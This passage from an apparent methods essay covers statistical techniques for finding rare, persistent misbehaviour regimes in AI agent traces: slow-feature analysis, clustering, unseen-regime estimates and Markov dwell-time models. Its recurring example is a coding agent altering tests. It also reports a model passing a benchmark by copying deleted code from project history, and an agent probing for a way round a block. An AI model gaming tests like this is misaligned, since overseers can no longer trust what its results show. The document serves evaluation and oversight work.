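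Wu and colleagues trained on 250,000 time steps of their test system. An evaluator with 10,000 windows and one visit to the regime has far less data, and a flexible network could easily memorise the quirks of a single rollout.

### Little evidence from language models

There appears to be no published study that applies TICA to language-model traces, so its value for finding regimes in them is untested. TICA's standard theory assumes that the system is in a steady state and that its movements look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. An agent working towards the end of a task is likely to violate both.

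Costa and colleagues used related methods on the worm data and recovered two well-known long-lived behaviours: fairly straight "runs" and abrupt changes of direction called "pirouettes". This result from outside chemistry is somewhat encouraging, but worms switch between these behaviours often, so each recording contained many examples.

The closest work on language models looks for slow features in activations. *Priors in Time* (2025) separates the part of the activations that earlier text predicts from the part that is new, and finds that the predictable part follows a smooth path through stories and code. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. A feature's state at token t is

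h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t),

where a(t) is its new activation and λ lies between 0 and 0.999. If remembering the past helps to reconstruct later activations, training raises λ.

Most features were fast, but a small group of slow ones carried information about context. Luo and colleagues had first checked whether documents contain lasting signals by comparing them with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. Signals faded faster in the mixed sequences, and only past activations from the true document helped reconstruct later ones. In a test on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), slow features kept the attack detectable over long contexts and influenced a monitor's judgement.

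These results show that an evaluator can find slow internal signals in language models without labels, but not that those signals reveal rare regimes. The training sequences were 256 tokens long, little more than one step for an agent that produces 200 tokens per step, whereas the regime in the running case lasts for hundreds of steps.

### False signals and how to check for them

No analysis of the traces can find a regime that the rollouts never entered. If they entered it only once, the method may detect it but will estimate its timescale poorly, because the estimate depends mainly on how long that visit lasted. If the mean dwell time is 400 steps, one visit in ten lasts less than about 42 steps, and another one in ten lasts more than about 920.

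A more common problem is that the slowest signal is something other than a regime. Context length, for example, rises at every step, and TICA will treat it as extremely slow. In rollouts of 50 windows, a steadily rising feature has a correlation of about 0.9975 with its value one window later, which gives a timescale of about 4,000 steps, eight times the length of the rollout. The subject of the task stays the same throughout a rollout, so it can look even slower.

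Behaviour also changes as a trace progresses. Across Ko and Geiping's debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing turns, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. An evaluator who looked only for slow change would find this general drift before any rare behaviour.

The simplest check is to plot the coordinate against the step number for each rollout. Progress usually produces a similar slope in every rollout, while a rare regime should produce a jump and then a plateau in a few of them. The evaluator can also subtract the average of all rollouts at each step, much as Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic. But this would also hide much of a regime that most rollouts enter at about the same time, as in the spiritual bliss conversations. The evaluator should therefore look at the average before subtracting it.

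The evaluator can separate the effect of context length from that of behaviour by starting some rollouts with a long stretch of harmless text. If the coordinate moves straight away, it probably measures length. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a similar control in their safety tests, replacing a model's dialogue with 59 turns of Wikipedia prose.

An evaluator can check whether a coordinate depends on a single rollout by refitting it with each rollout left out in turn. A coordinate that disappears when one rollout is left out may still reflect a real regime, since a rare regime may appear only once. The evaluator should read that rollout and rerun the system from the same starting point before naming the pattern or assigning it a timescale.

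The names given to coordinates also need testing. *ICA Lens* (2026), which looks for components in the activations of GPT-2 Small without using their order in time, labels one component as financial because it becomes active near "bank", "deposit" and "cash". The component also responds to text about stopping somewhere and waiting in line. The paper treats such labels as hypotheses and tests them with purpose-written prompts. An evaluator who thinks a coordinate measures "altering tests" could similarly check it on windows in which the agent edits tests for good reasons.

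Finally, the evaluator can check whether the whole procedure detects a regime by planting one. They instruct the agent to alter tests for 200 steps in one extra rollout, add the trace to the others without a label, and repeat the analysis. If none of the coordinates they keep separates the 20 windows covering those steps from the rest, the procedure would probably miss a natural regime of the same size. If one does, that is only mildly reassuring, because instructed behaviour may be easier to spot than behaviour that arises on its own.

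## Grouping traces into regimes

A slow coordinate gives each window a score, but the evaluator still has to decide which windows show the same behaviour. Most grouping methods favour large groups, so they can easily merge a small group into a larger one or discard it.

### Windows rather than whole rollouts

Suppose an agent alters tests during the last 50 steps of a 500-step rollout. If the rollout is divided into ten-step windows, this regime fills 5 of the 50 windows. If the regime shifts those windows by five standard deviations on some coordinate, it shifts the average of the whole rollout by only half a standard deviation. Rollouts on different tasks can easily differ by that much, so an evaluator who groups whole rollouts will probably miss the regime.

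Such short stretches are common even in the running case, where about one entry in five leaves 50 steps or fewer in the trace.

### Five windows among ten thousand

The whole budget gives 10,000 windows. Suppose ten features describe each window, the features are independent and have equal variance across ordinary windows, and the regime's five windows lie five standard deviations from the ordinary mean on one feature. Common grouping methods treat these five windows very differently.

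*k-means* places a chosen number of centres, k, and assigns each window to the nearest one, minimising the total squared distance between windows and their centres. Giving the regime's five windows their own centre reduces that total by about 5 × 5² = 125, while splitting an ordinary group of 1,000 windows in half reduces it by about 640. Splitting ordinary groups therefore reduces the total more until they hold fewer than about 200 windows, which takes roughly 50 centres. With only ten centres, the regime will be grouped with about a thousand ordinary windows.

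In their worm study, Costa and colleagues first used k-means to divide about 400,000 posture sequences into 1,000 small states, then joined the states that tended to follow one another. Dividing 10,000 windows into 1,000 states would leave an average of ten windows in each, too few to learn which states follow which.

*Density-based clustering* finds areas where windows lie closer together than in the surrounding space, and labels the remaining windows as outliers. In HDBSCAN, a popular version, the evaluator sets a minimum cluster size. The regime can form a cluster if the minimum is five, but not if it is six. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long bioinformatics studies, applied HDBSCAN to descriptions of failures with a minimum of 60. This gave 15 clusters containing 54 per cent of the failed attempts. That minimum suits a list of common failures, but a failure that occurred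 59 times could not have formed its own cluster.

A *hidden Markov model* assumes that each window comes from one of a few hidden states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, so it uses the order of the windows. Adding a state for the five windows improves the fit by about 50 units of log-likelihood. Matching the windows adds 5 × 5²/2 = 62.5 units, and the unlikely moves into and out of the state reduce this by about 12. If the five windows came from five different rollouts, the gain would be only about 25, because there would be five unlikely moves into the state. The larger gain for unbroken runs is useful in a search for persistent behaviour.

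However, the new state also needs ten averages and two transition probabilities. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for complexity, subtracts 4.6 units for each of these 12 parameters, or about 55 in total, so the model might or might not keep the state. With 384 features instead of ten, the penalty would be nearly 1,800 units and the model would not keep the state.

*Change-point detection* looks for steps where the statistics of a trace shift. It treats each rollout separately, so the regime makes up a tenth of the data instead of a two-thousandth. The average of the regime's five windows is more than ten standard errors from the average of the other 45. Chance would rarely produce a gap much above five standard errors, even in a search over every possible stretch of all 200 rollouts. A regime that moved its windows by only two standard deviations would not stand out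 from chance.

The method also marks every ordinary change, such as the move from reading code to writing it, and it can't show whether stretches from two rollouts contain the same behaviour. It misses the regime if a rollout enters it at the first step and never leaves, because there is no change to detect.

| Method | What happens to the five windows | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|
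| k-means | They disappear into a large ordinary group | Number of centres |
| Density-based clustering | They form a small cluster or become outliers | Minimum cluster size |
| Hidden Markov model | They may get their own state | Number of features and states |
| Change-point detection | They stand out from the rest of their rollout | Size of the shift |

A reasonable compromise is to cut each rollout at its change points, average the windows in each segment, and group the segments. The regime becomes one segment among perhaps a thousand, but its average is much less noisy than any of its windows.

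### Reading the outliers

Some analyses drop outliers before anyone reads them, which can discard a regime that has appeared only once. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses agent failures, avoids this by having no minimum group size. It keeps splitting each group until its members seem to share one error or only a single failure is left.

There may be too many outliers to read. If the share were the same as in *OmicsBench*, an evaluator with 10,000 windows would have about 4,600 of them. The evaluator can look for runs of outliers, because a persistent regime should produce several in a row. If a tenth of all windows were outliers and they fell at random, the chance of five in a row anywhere in the 200 rollouts would be only about 8 per cent, so any such run is worth reading first. If 46 per cent were outliers, chance would produce about 100 runs of five or more, and the evaluator would need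 a stricter definition of an outlier.

Some runs will be long only because the task is unusual. An evaluator can usually see this within a minute of opening the trace, so checking these runs is a minor problem compared with missing the regime.

### One trajectory at three radii

The number of regimes an evaluator finds can depend on a single setting. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) asked a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, to make a sentence about music sound slightly more natural, then had it rewrite each result in the same way, for 50 iterations. The embeddings of the successive versions formed a path that could settle or keep moving.

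Tacheny defines a cluster as an unbroken stretch of the path in which each version has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and lies within a chosen radius of the cluster's centre. The cluster ends after more than two violations of these conditions in a row, and Tacheny sets aside shorter interruptions as outliers.

| Radius | Clusters, by iteration |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 |
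| 0.2 | 0–18, 21–50 |
| 0.3 | 0–50 |

The main analysis uses the middle radius, which gives two lasting clusters with 6 and 9 outliers. The sentences in the first cluster are mostly about bridging cultural divides, while those in the second increasingly describe music as a shared emotional language. When Tacheny instead told the model to summarise and negate the sentence each time, no cluster formed at any radius.

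Tacheny considers the result robust because the path settles at all three radii. This supports the claim that the path settles, but an evaluator counting regimes could report one, two or five, depending on the radius. Steady drift could also produce a similar pattern, because a smaller radius cuts a moving path into more pieces. The best evidence for a real change is that a break appears near iteration 20 at both of the smaller radii. The paper also describes the spread within clusters as falling steadily at every radius, but at a radius of 0.1 the successive values are 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080.

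Tacheny warns that 50 iterations can't establish long-term stability, and that doing so would require the probabilities of entering a cluster and staying in it. Someone who stopped this path at iteration 18 would have seen one stable cluster and no sign of the next. The second cluster was still going at iteration 50, so its duration is censored. The example also covers only one path from one model.

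### How separate the groups are

Ko and Geiping already knew which model had produced each debate endpoint, so they needed only to check whether the models' endpoints formed separate groups. Their basin separation score for model A is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A),

where W(A) is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation.

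That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads and the squared distance D² between their centres, so

S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A).

The score is always at least 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Gemini Flash's 4.08 is the sum of 1, 1.99 from the spread of its neighbour, and 1.09 from the distance between the centres. For Nemotron, the distance contributes only 0.31.

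The last term, D²/W(A), is therefore more informative than the total. An evaluator can also shuffle the group labels many times and check whether the real labels separate the traces better than the shuffled ones. Ko and Geiping do this 1,000 times for a related measure, the silhouette score. They also found that repeated debates returned to similar regions, which is better evidence than a score above 1.

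### Comparing models is easier

An evaluator comparing models knows which model produced each trace and usually has many traces per model. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) converted 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations into high-level actions such as searching, editing and testing. An agent's average profile was enough to identify the same agent in other repositories and programming languages, without tool names or success rates. The study did not fully control the mix of tasks across repositories, so some of the match may come from the tasks.

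There were more than 1,000 runs per configuration on average. Averaging over that many runs gives a precise profile but hides anything that happened in only one of them.

Comparing groups can still reveal unexpected behaviour if it is common enough in one of them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The tool embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map, and highlights areas where one model's actions are much denser than those of the others. A person then reads examples from those areas.

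On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map showed an unusual concentration of actions by MiniMax-M2.5, which was finding the original code in the project's history and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reader would have to check before finding a confirmed case, on this benchmark and two others with known problems.

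| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

For the HDBSCAN row, the researchers clustered the other groups' actions and started with the target's actions that fit those clusters worst. The best minimum cluster sizes on the three benchmarks were 128, 256 and 2. They could find these values only because they already knew the answers, and even with them HDBSCAN did worse than random reading on SWE-bench.

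The bad actions made up 1.1 per cent of the total on ImpossibleBench and 2 per cent on SWE-bench. A regime that appears in five of 10,000 windows (0.05 per cent) is at least 20 times rarer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour from very few runs may not form a visible cluster. Comparing the two groups also can't highlight a regime that is equally common in both.

### Naming a group

A group's name should describe something another reader could recognise in a new trace. The simplest way to choose a name is to read several windows from the middle of the group, several from its edge, and some similar windows outside it. If the proposed name also fits the windows outside the group, it is too broad.

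Language models can do much of this reading. In *OmicsBench*, a model named each cluster after reading its eight most central descriptions and three from its boundary. One name described choosing genes by keyword instead of by a statistical test. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted failures of cooperating agents into 16 clusters. It banned vague names such as "verification" and required names that described observable behaviour, such as moving without confirming the layout. *ProbeAgent* more strictly requires a description to fit every failure in the group and none of the nearest failures outside it. If no description passes, the group stays unresolved.

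A cluster's name may seem sensible and still not be enough to identify which new texts belong to it. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet name 64 clusters of text, then assign held-out texts to clusters using only the names and descriptions. The model was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. Those clusters were based on subject matter, and names for subtle behaviour may be less reliable.

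For a rare regime, false alarms matter more than overall accuracy. If a reader or a model wrongly applies the regime's name to 1 per cent of ordinary windows, there will be about 100 false matches among the 10,000 windows, compared with five real ones. The held-out windows should also come from different rollouts, because neighbouring windows share a task and a style. If only one rollout contains the regime, the evaluator has to produce new examples by rerunning that rollout from its starting point or continuing it from a state saved shortly before the regime began.

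Human readers can check both the groups and their names. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), five annotators tried to spot one outside example mixed in with examples from each cluster. If annotators can't spot it, the cluster probably has no clear common feature. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) measured how well a person and a language model agreed on names for failures, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.72 for failures described in research papers and 0.81 for failures reported on GitHub. This is good agreement on how to apply an agreed list of names, but it doesn't show that clustering would have produced the right list.

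Once a group has a name, giving an automated judge examples of it can improve or worsen detection. Zhong and colleagues gave judges six examples of cheating, which helped two older models but made GPT-5.4-mini worse. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, its detection rate fell from 86 to 58 per cent. They suggest that the examples may have narrowed its judgements to particular kinds of cheating. An evaluator who is still looking for new regimes should therefore do some of the judging without examples.

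### Checking that a group is stable

A group may depend on the particular rollouts, the algorithm's random start or the embedding. The evaluator should vary each of these and mainly track whether the same windows end up together and apart from the rest, because the number of groups can stay the same while their members change.

To test the dependence on rollouts, the evaluator draws 200 rollouts at random from the original 200, with replacement, and repeats the grouping. It is important to draw whole rollouts, since drawing windows would treat five windows from one visit as independent evidence. But this test is hard on rare regimes. A rollout has a

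(1 − 1/200)^200 ≈ 37 per cent

chance of being absent from the new sample, so a real regime that appeared in one rollout will vanish from more than a third of the repeats. Two rollouts reduce this to about 13 per cent. It is therefore more informative to look only at the repeats that include a rollout with the regime.

Rerunning with new random starts takes little work, and it matters for k-means and two-dimensional maps because their results can change from run to run. Changing the embedding is a stronger test. When Zhong and colleagues replaced both their summarising model and their embedding with older ones, a reader would still have reached a confirmed case within about four actions on all three benchmarks.

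Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems if the methods all use the same data. In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026), several methods found five clusters in conversations with DeepSeek V3. One was a "sensual / embodied" cluster, and about a fifth of the input conversations were close to pornographic. Bricknell warns that the content had a large influence and that the five clusters probably don't represent all the model's possible attractors. Running new conversations with a different mix of subjects would test this.

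### What is still unseen

The evaluator can also use these groups to estimate the chance that the next rollout will show a new regime. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of regimes seen exactly once divided by the number of rollouts. If six regimes have each appeared in only one of 200 rollouts, the estimate is 6/200, or 3 per cent.

To see why this works, consider a regime that each rollout has a probability p of showing. The chance that it is absent from n rollouts and then appears in the next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears in exactly one of n + 1 rollouts is (n + 1) times as large, because the single appearance could be in any of them. Adding over all regimes gives the identity that *Forking* (2026) uses for text continuations:

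expected number of new regimes in the next rollout = expected number seen once in n + 1 rollouts / (n + 1).

With 200 rollouts, dividing by n instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference. If a rollout can show several new regimes, the chance that it shows at least one is slightly lower than this expected number.

The estimate is rough. Treating the six as a Poisson count gives a range of about 1.1 to 6.5 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities, but with 200 rollouts its 95 per cent margin is 36 percentage points, too wide to be useful.

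A 3 per cent chance of seeing a new regime could come from one unseen regime or from hundreds of very rare ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions Chao's lower bound, a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Its usual form is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With six regimes seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is at least nine unseen regimes.

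All these figures depend on how the evaluator has grouped the traces.

| Grouping of the same 200 rollouts | Regimes seen in exactly one rollout | Estimated chance of a new regime |
|---|---|---|
| Original grouping | 6 | 3% |
| Two of the six merged with each other | 4 | 2% |
| Three of the six merged into common regimes | 3 | 1.5% |
| A regime seen in eight rollouts split into eight variants | 14 | 7% |
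| Everything unusual merged into "misbehaviour" | 0 | 0% |

The system is the same in every row, and only the meaning of "new" changes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped text by shared words, which puts paraphrases in separate groups. This raises the number of items seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds. Minimum cluster sizes make estimates too low. A 500-step rollout has 50 windows, so with any minimum above 50, no regime can appear in just one rollout, and the estimate will be zero whatever the system does.

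In their study of coding agents, Li and colleagues had a model describe each failed session, then clustered the descriptions into 538 categories, with an average of fewer than two sessions in each. Because the categories were so fine, new ones kept appearing for a long time. Even with perfect labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent.

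They also suggest a more practical definition, which counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. By this rule, altering a test and deleting one are the same regime if write-protecting the test files would stop both. An evaluator should choose a grouping rule before counting, and also report the estimate for a coarser and a finer grouping.

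## Measuring how often a regime starts and how long it lasts

Once a group of windows has a name and a rule for recognising it, the evaluator can measure the regime's entry rate and dwell time. Dwell time needs particular care because many visits to the regime are still going when the rollout stops.

### Visits that the rollout cuts off

Suppose the traces contain three visits to the regime. Two end after 120 and 260 steps, and the third is still going at 310 steps when the rollout stops. The two finished visits average 190 steps, which probably underestimates the mean visit length because the longest visits are the least likely to finish before the rollout stops.

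If the chance of leaving, q, is the same at every step, the unfinished visit is useful too. The three visits contain 690 steps in the regime and two exits. The probability of this record is

q² × (1 − q)^688,

which is highest when q = 2/690. The estimated mean dwell time is therefore total time divided by exits, or 345 steps. With only two exits, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 95 to 2,850 steps.

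In the running case, only about 43 per cent of visits end before the rollout does. Those visits last 135 steps on average, a third of the true mean of 400. Dividing the total steps spent in the regime by the number of exits removes the bias from averaging only completed visits. Each visit contributes an average of 172 steps and 0.43 exits, and 172/0.43 is 400. If no visit ends, the evaluator can give only a lower limit on the mean dwell time. For example, after 340 steps in the regime without an exit, the rule of three puts that limit at 113 steps, with 95 per cent confidence.

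The simplest improvement is to keep running any rollout that is in the regime at step 500. Observing ten exits takes about 4,000 steps in the regime, or 4 per cent of the budget, and gives an estimate of the dwell time with a relative error of about 32 per cent. Observing ten entries would take about 500,000 steps outside the regime. Once the evaluator has a few examples, the dwell time is therefore much easier to measure than the entry rate.

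The chance of leaving may also change during a visit. The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't assume a constant rate, and it works for dwell times as well as onset times. For the three visits, it gives a median of 260 steps but no mean, because the longest visit had not ended when observation stopped.

The way the evaluator finds visits also affects their measured length. Sampling random moments in a long-running system catches long visits more often, because they take up more of the time. If the exit rate is constant and the true mean is 400 steps, visits caught this way last 800 steps on average, but counting only the steps after the sampled moment brings the average back to 400.

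### A two-state model

A Markov state model combines entry and exit in one table. For the running case, the probabilities per step are:

| Present state | Ordinary at the next step | In the regime at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |
| In the regime | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |

These probabilities give the same long-run share of time in the regime as before, about 0.8 per cent. For a system that starts outside the regime, the probability of being in it after t steps is

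0.0079 × (1 − 0.99748^t).

Subtracting the two switching probabilities from 1 gives 0.99748, which corresponds to the timescale of about 400 steps that a perfect slow coordinate would have. In a Markov state model, this timescale is called the *relaxation time*, the time the system takes to lose most of the influence of its starting state.

Rollouts of 500 steps are too short to reach the long-run share.

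| Rollout length | Chance of being in the regime at the last step | Share of all steps in the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.57% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 steps | 0.79% | 0.64% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.79% | 0.76% |

The model predicts the gap between the observed 0.34 per cent and the long-run 0.8 per cent, because every rollout starts outside the regime. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model has failed.

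### Joining short runs

To estimate the table from traces, the evaluator chooses a lag, such as 50 steps. For each starting state, the evaluator counts how often the system is in each state after that lag and divides by the number of starts. The proportions in each row don't depend on how many runs start in that state, so the evaluator can start many runs in rare states.

Suppose the evaluator starts 100 runs of 50 steps from saved states inside the regime, and 12 have left it by the end. The chance of staying for 50 steps is then 0.88, and the timescale is −50/ln 0.88, or about 390 steps, which is almost eight times the length of each run.

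Short runs can also show how rarely a regime starts if the system reaches it through intermediate states. Suppose a coding agent moves from ordinary work to being blocked, then to probing for a way round the block, and then to the regime. In each 50-step lag, it has a 2 per cent chance of moving forward from any of these states. When it is blocked or probing, it also has a 50 per cent chance of falling back one state. The expected number of lags for each move is:

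- ordinary work to blocked: 1/0.02 = 50
- blocked to probing: (1 + 0.5 × 50)/0.02 = 1,300
- probing to the regime: (1 + 0.5 × 1,300)/0.02 = 32,550.

The later moves take longer because the agent usually falls back and has to repeat the earlier ones. Together the moves take 33,900 lags, or about 1.7 million steps. A direct search of 100,000 steps would find at most about 0.06 entries on average. Running 500 short runs from each of the three states takes 75,000 steps and gives about ten forward moves of each kind. The total estimated from these runs has a relative error of about 55 per cent.

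The evaluator first has to find states in which the agent is blocked or probing, perhaps by using splitting or by taking them from earlier tests. The saved states should come from a range of tasks and histories, as with any late start.

### Checking the model

One check is to repeat the estimate with longer lags. If the model is sound, the timescale should stay about the same. If the judge misses 5 per cent of the regime's windows at random, each miss looks like an exit followed by a quick return, so the estimated timescale is far too short at small lags.

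| Lag | Estimated timescale in the running case |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 131 steps |
| 50 steps | 282 steps |
| 100 steps | 330 steps |
| 200 steps | 360 steps |
| 400 steps | 378 steps |

The estimate rises towards the true value of just under 400 because a brief error matters less over a longer interval. The evaluator should normally use the shortest lag at which the timescale has levelled off. Very long lags waste data, since a 500-step rollout has only 100 pairs of steps that are 400 steps apart.

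The *Chapman–Kolmogorov test* checks the model's predictions directly. If T(τ) is the table for a lag of τ steps, then the table for k times that lag should be

T(kτ) = T(τ)^k.

With the same faulty judge, extrapolating from the 10-step table gives a 47 per cent chance that the judge still detects the regime after 100 steps. A direct count at 100 steps would give 74 per cent, so the model fails the test. The evaluator could use a longer lag or ignore gaps of a single window.

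Both checks need more than a few visits. The running case typically supplies only two entries, which makes the estimates so uncertain that almost any model would pass. The checks also provide no information about intervals longer than the longest run.

### Missing states and hidden memory

A Markov state model contains no information about states that the runs never entered. It can also be badly wrong if the traces show entry but no exit. In the running case, there is about a 29 per cent chance that the 200 rollouts contain at least one entry and no exit. The estimated chance of leaving would then be zero, and the model would imply that the system eventually enters the regime and never leaves.

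The model also assumes that the future depends only on the present state. Suppose half of all visits are brief lapses with a mean dwell time of 40 steps, and the other half have a mean of 760 steps, perhaps because the agent has saved a note recommending the behaviour. The overall mean is still 400 steps. But if the evaluator starts 50-step runs on entry and divides the total time in the regime by the number of exits, the estimate is only 99 steps, because most exits in such short runs come from the brief lapses. A model with a mean of 99 steps predicts that about 2 per cent of visits last at least 400 steps, but 30 per cent do.

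The evaluator could divide the regime into two states, with and without the note. If the cause is unknown, comparing the exit rates of recent and long-standing visits can show that the evaluator's model is missing something. The evaluator needs some long runs to confirm that the correction works.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, argue that a memoryless model suits agents that run far beyond their context window, because these agents must condense what they keep. They count everything the agent retains, such as code, files and summaries, as part of its state. A label such as "altering tests" leaves out most of this, so their argument doesn't justify a memoryless two-state model of behaviour.

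### Metastability in theory

A system is *metastable* if it settles quickly within a group of states but rarely moves between groups. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that write out their reasoning. In its theoretical model, each state is a statement, and easy reasoning steps connect statements into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as seeing which theorem to use, connect the clusters and have a small probability proportional to ε.

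Their definition compares two probabilities for a set A, which here contains one representative statement from each cluster. For x in A and y outside it, the ratio is

P(from x, reach another member of A before returning to x) / P(from y, reach A before returning to y).

The set is metastable if the largest value of this ratio tends to zero as ε does. This means that getting from one representative to another must be much harder than getting from an ordinary statement to any representative.

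If there are K clusters of about M statements each, the expected time to reach a target is on the order of KM/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The system spends roughly 1/M of its time at a statement with a way out, leaves from there with probability about ε, and has to do this about K times. For example, if a cluster has 100 statements and the only way out has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a visit to the cluster lasts about 100,000 steps.

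This supports using a small table when movement within a regime is much faster than movement out of it. But Kim and colleagues warn that their own cluster-level table doesn't exactly reproduce the moves between clusters. It is built from the probability of reaching another cluster before returning to the starting statement, so two clusters can have a positive entry even with no direct link. They call their work a toy model. It assumes that each statement depends only on the one before, and it doesn't measure regimes in a real language model.

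### Detailed balance in agents

A Markov chain satisfies *detailed balance* if, in the long run, it moves from f to g as often as from g to f:

π(f) × P(f to g) = π(g) × P(g to f),

where π is the long-run share of time in each state. The standard theory of TICA makes the same assumption. Every two-state chain that moves in both directions meets it automatically, but a chain of three states can circulate. For example, an agent might usually go from editing to testing to searching and back to editing, and seldom in the opposite direction.

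The usual test multiplies the three probabilities around such a loop in each direction. Under detailed balance, the two products must be equal. Song and colleagues ran this test on a task that gives a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, Z = 26) and asks for another. They made 20,000 attempts with each of three models. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words, and its 140 testable loops agreed with detailed balance within sampling error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words, mostly "attitude".

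They also studied an agent that fits formulas to data, using 50,228 recorded transitions. For each pair of formulas, they compared the log ratio of the forward and backward probabilities with the difference between the formulas' fitted scores. Under detailed balance, the two quantities should be equal. The table shows how well they matched, along with two controls, one with randomised destinations and one with data generated to obey detailed balance.

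| Task | Measured correlation | Random destinations | Detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless number strings, GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless number strings, Qwen | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The agents with meaningful states came closer to detailed balance than those with random strings, but none satisfied it fully. The correlation for formulas covers only pairs with moves in both directions, and about 93 per cent of the connected pairs had moves in one direction only. Song and colleagues found most of these one-way pairs compatible with detailed balance, but many were based on a single observation.

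For an evaluator, the study is a better example of joining short runs than of measuring persistence. The word table came from single steps started from many different words, and 630 of the 645 words formed one set in which each could lead to every other. But each call in the word tasks started from a single word, so the test could not show the effect of a long history. The analysis of the formula agent also left out steps that repeated the same formula, so it gives no dwell times. According to the paper, the approach may make no sense for agents with many tool calls and outside interactions, which are the agents evaluators most often need to study.

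### Traps in masked language models

Long visits have been measured directly in a different type of model, the masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. BERT is one example. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) repeatedly hid one randomly chosen token of a sentence and let the model fill the gap. They ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps and recorded a trap when the sentence's embedding barely changed over a 300-step window.

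The 17 traps found lasted 671 steps on average, ranging from 150 to 4,950. The longest was a string of 15 full stops, and without it the mean falls to about 400. The traps filled about 11,400 of the 300,000 steps, or 3.8 per cent. A trap began about once per 17,000 steps spent outside traps, so as a group these traps are roughly three times as common as the regime in the running case, and they last somewhat longer.

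The end of the run also cut off some visits here, so their full durations are unknown. In other examples from the paper, a sentence about "ornamental guacamole" lasted from step 2,000 to the end of the run at step 10,000, and another trap lasted from step 6,000 to the end. The paper doesn't mention correcting its mean duration for cut-off visits, a correction that would raise the mean. However, a rule based on 300-step windows probably misses many short traps, which makes the mean too high.

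The boundary of a trap is also uncertain. Four traps in one chain were versions of a sentence about population density, and the chain moved among them for more than 3,000 steps in total. An evaluator could count this as four visits of several hundred steps each or as one long visit.

Sana and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast a chain can leave a trap. Suppose every change that would leave the trap replaces the model's top choice with a token that scores at least Δ lower. The chance of leaving at each step is then at most

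V × exp(−Δ/τ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Lower temperatures can therefore make escape exponentially slower. For the string of full stops, however, the formula gives a limit of about 17, which is useless for a probability. Only four of the 17 traps met the theorem's condition at all. The other 13 contained at least one token that wasn't the model's top choice, but the surrounding words still kept the sentence stable.

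The same paper gives evidence against assuming detailed balance. Its "rectangle test" changes two words in each order and compares the probabilities, which amounts to following a loop of four sentences in both directions. All five masked models failed. The logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, so one direction was typically about twice as likely as the other.

These chains change one token at a time in a short sentence, while an agent adds new actions to a long history. The study shows that a language model's probabilities can produce long-lived states, but the durations it reports don't apply to agents.

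### Testing persistence by intervention

An evaluator can also disturb a system and see whether it returns to its earlier behaviour. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), gpt-4o-mini repeatedly continued a text for 30 steps. At step 15, Kaplanski added text from a late stage of another run. Kaplanski grouped embeddings of the runs' recent text into 12 clusters and mainly tested whether the added text moved a run to another cluster permanently.

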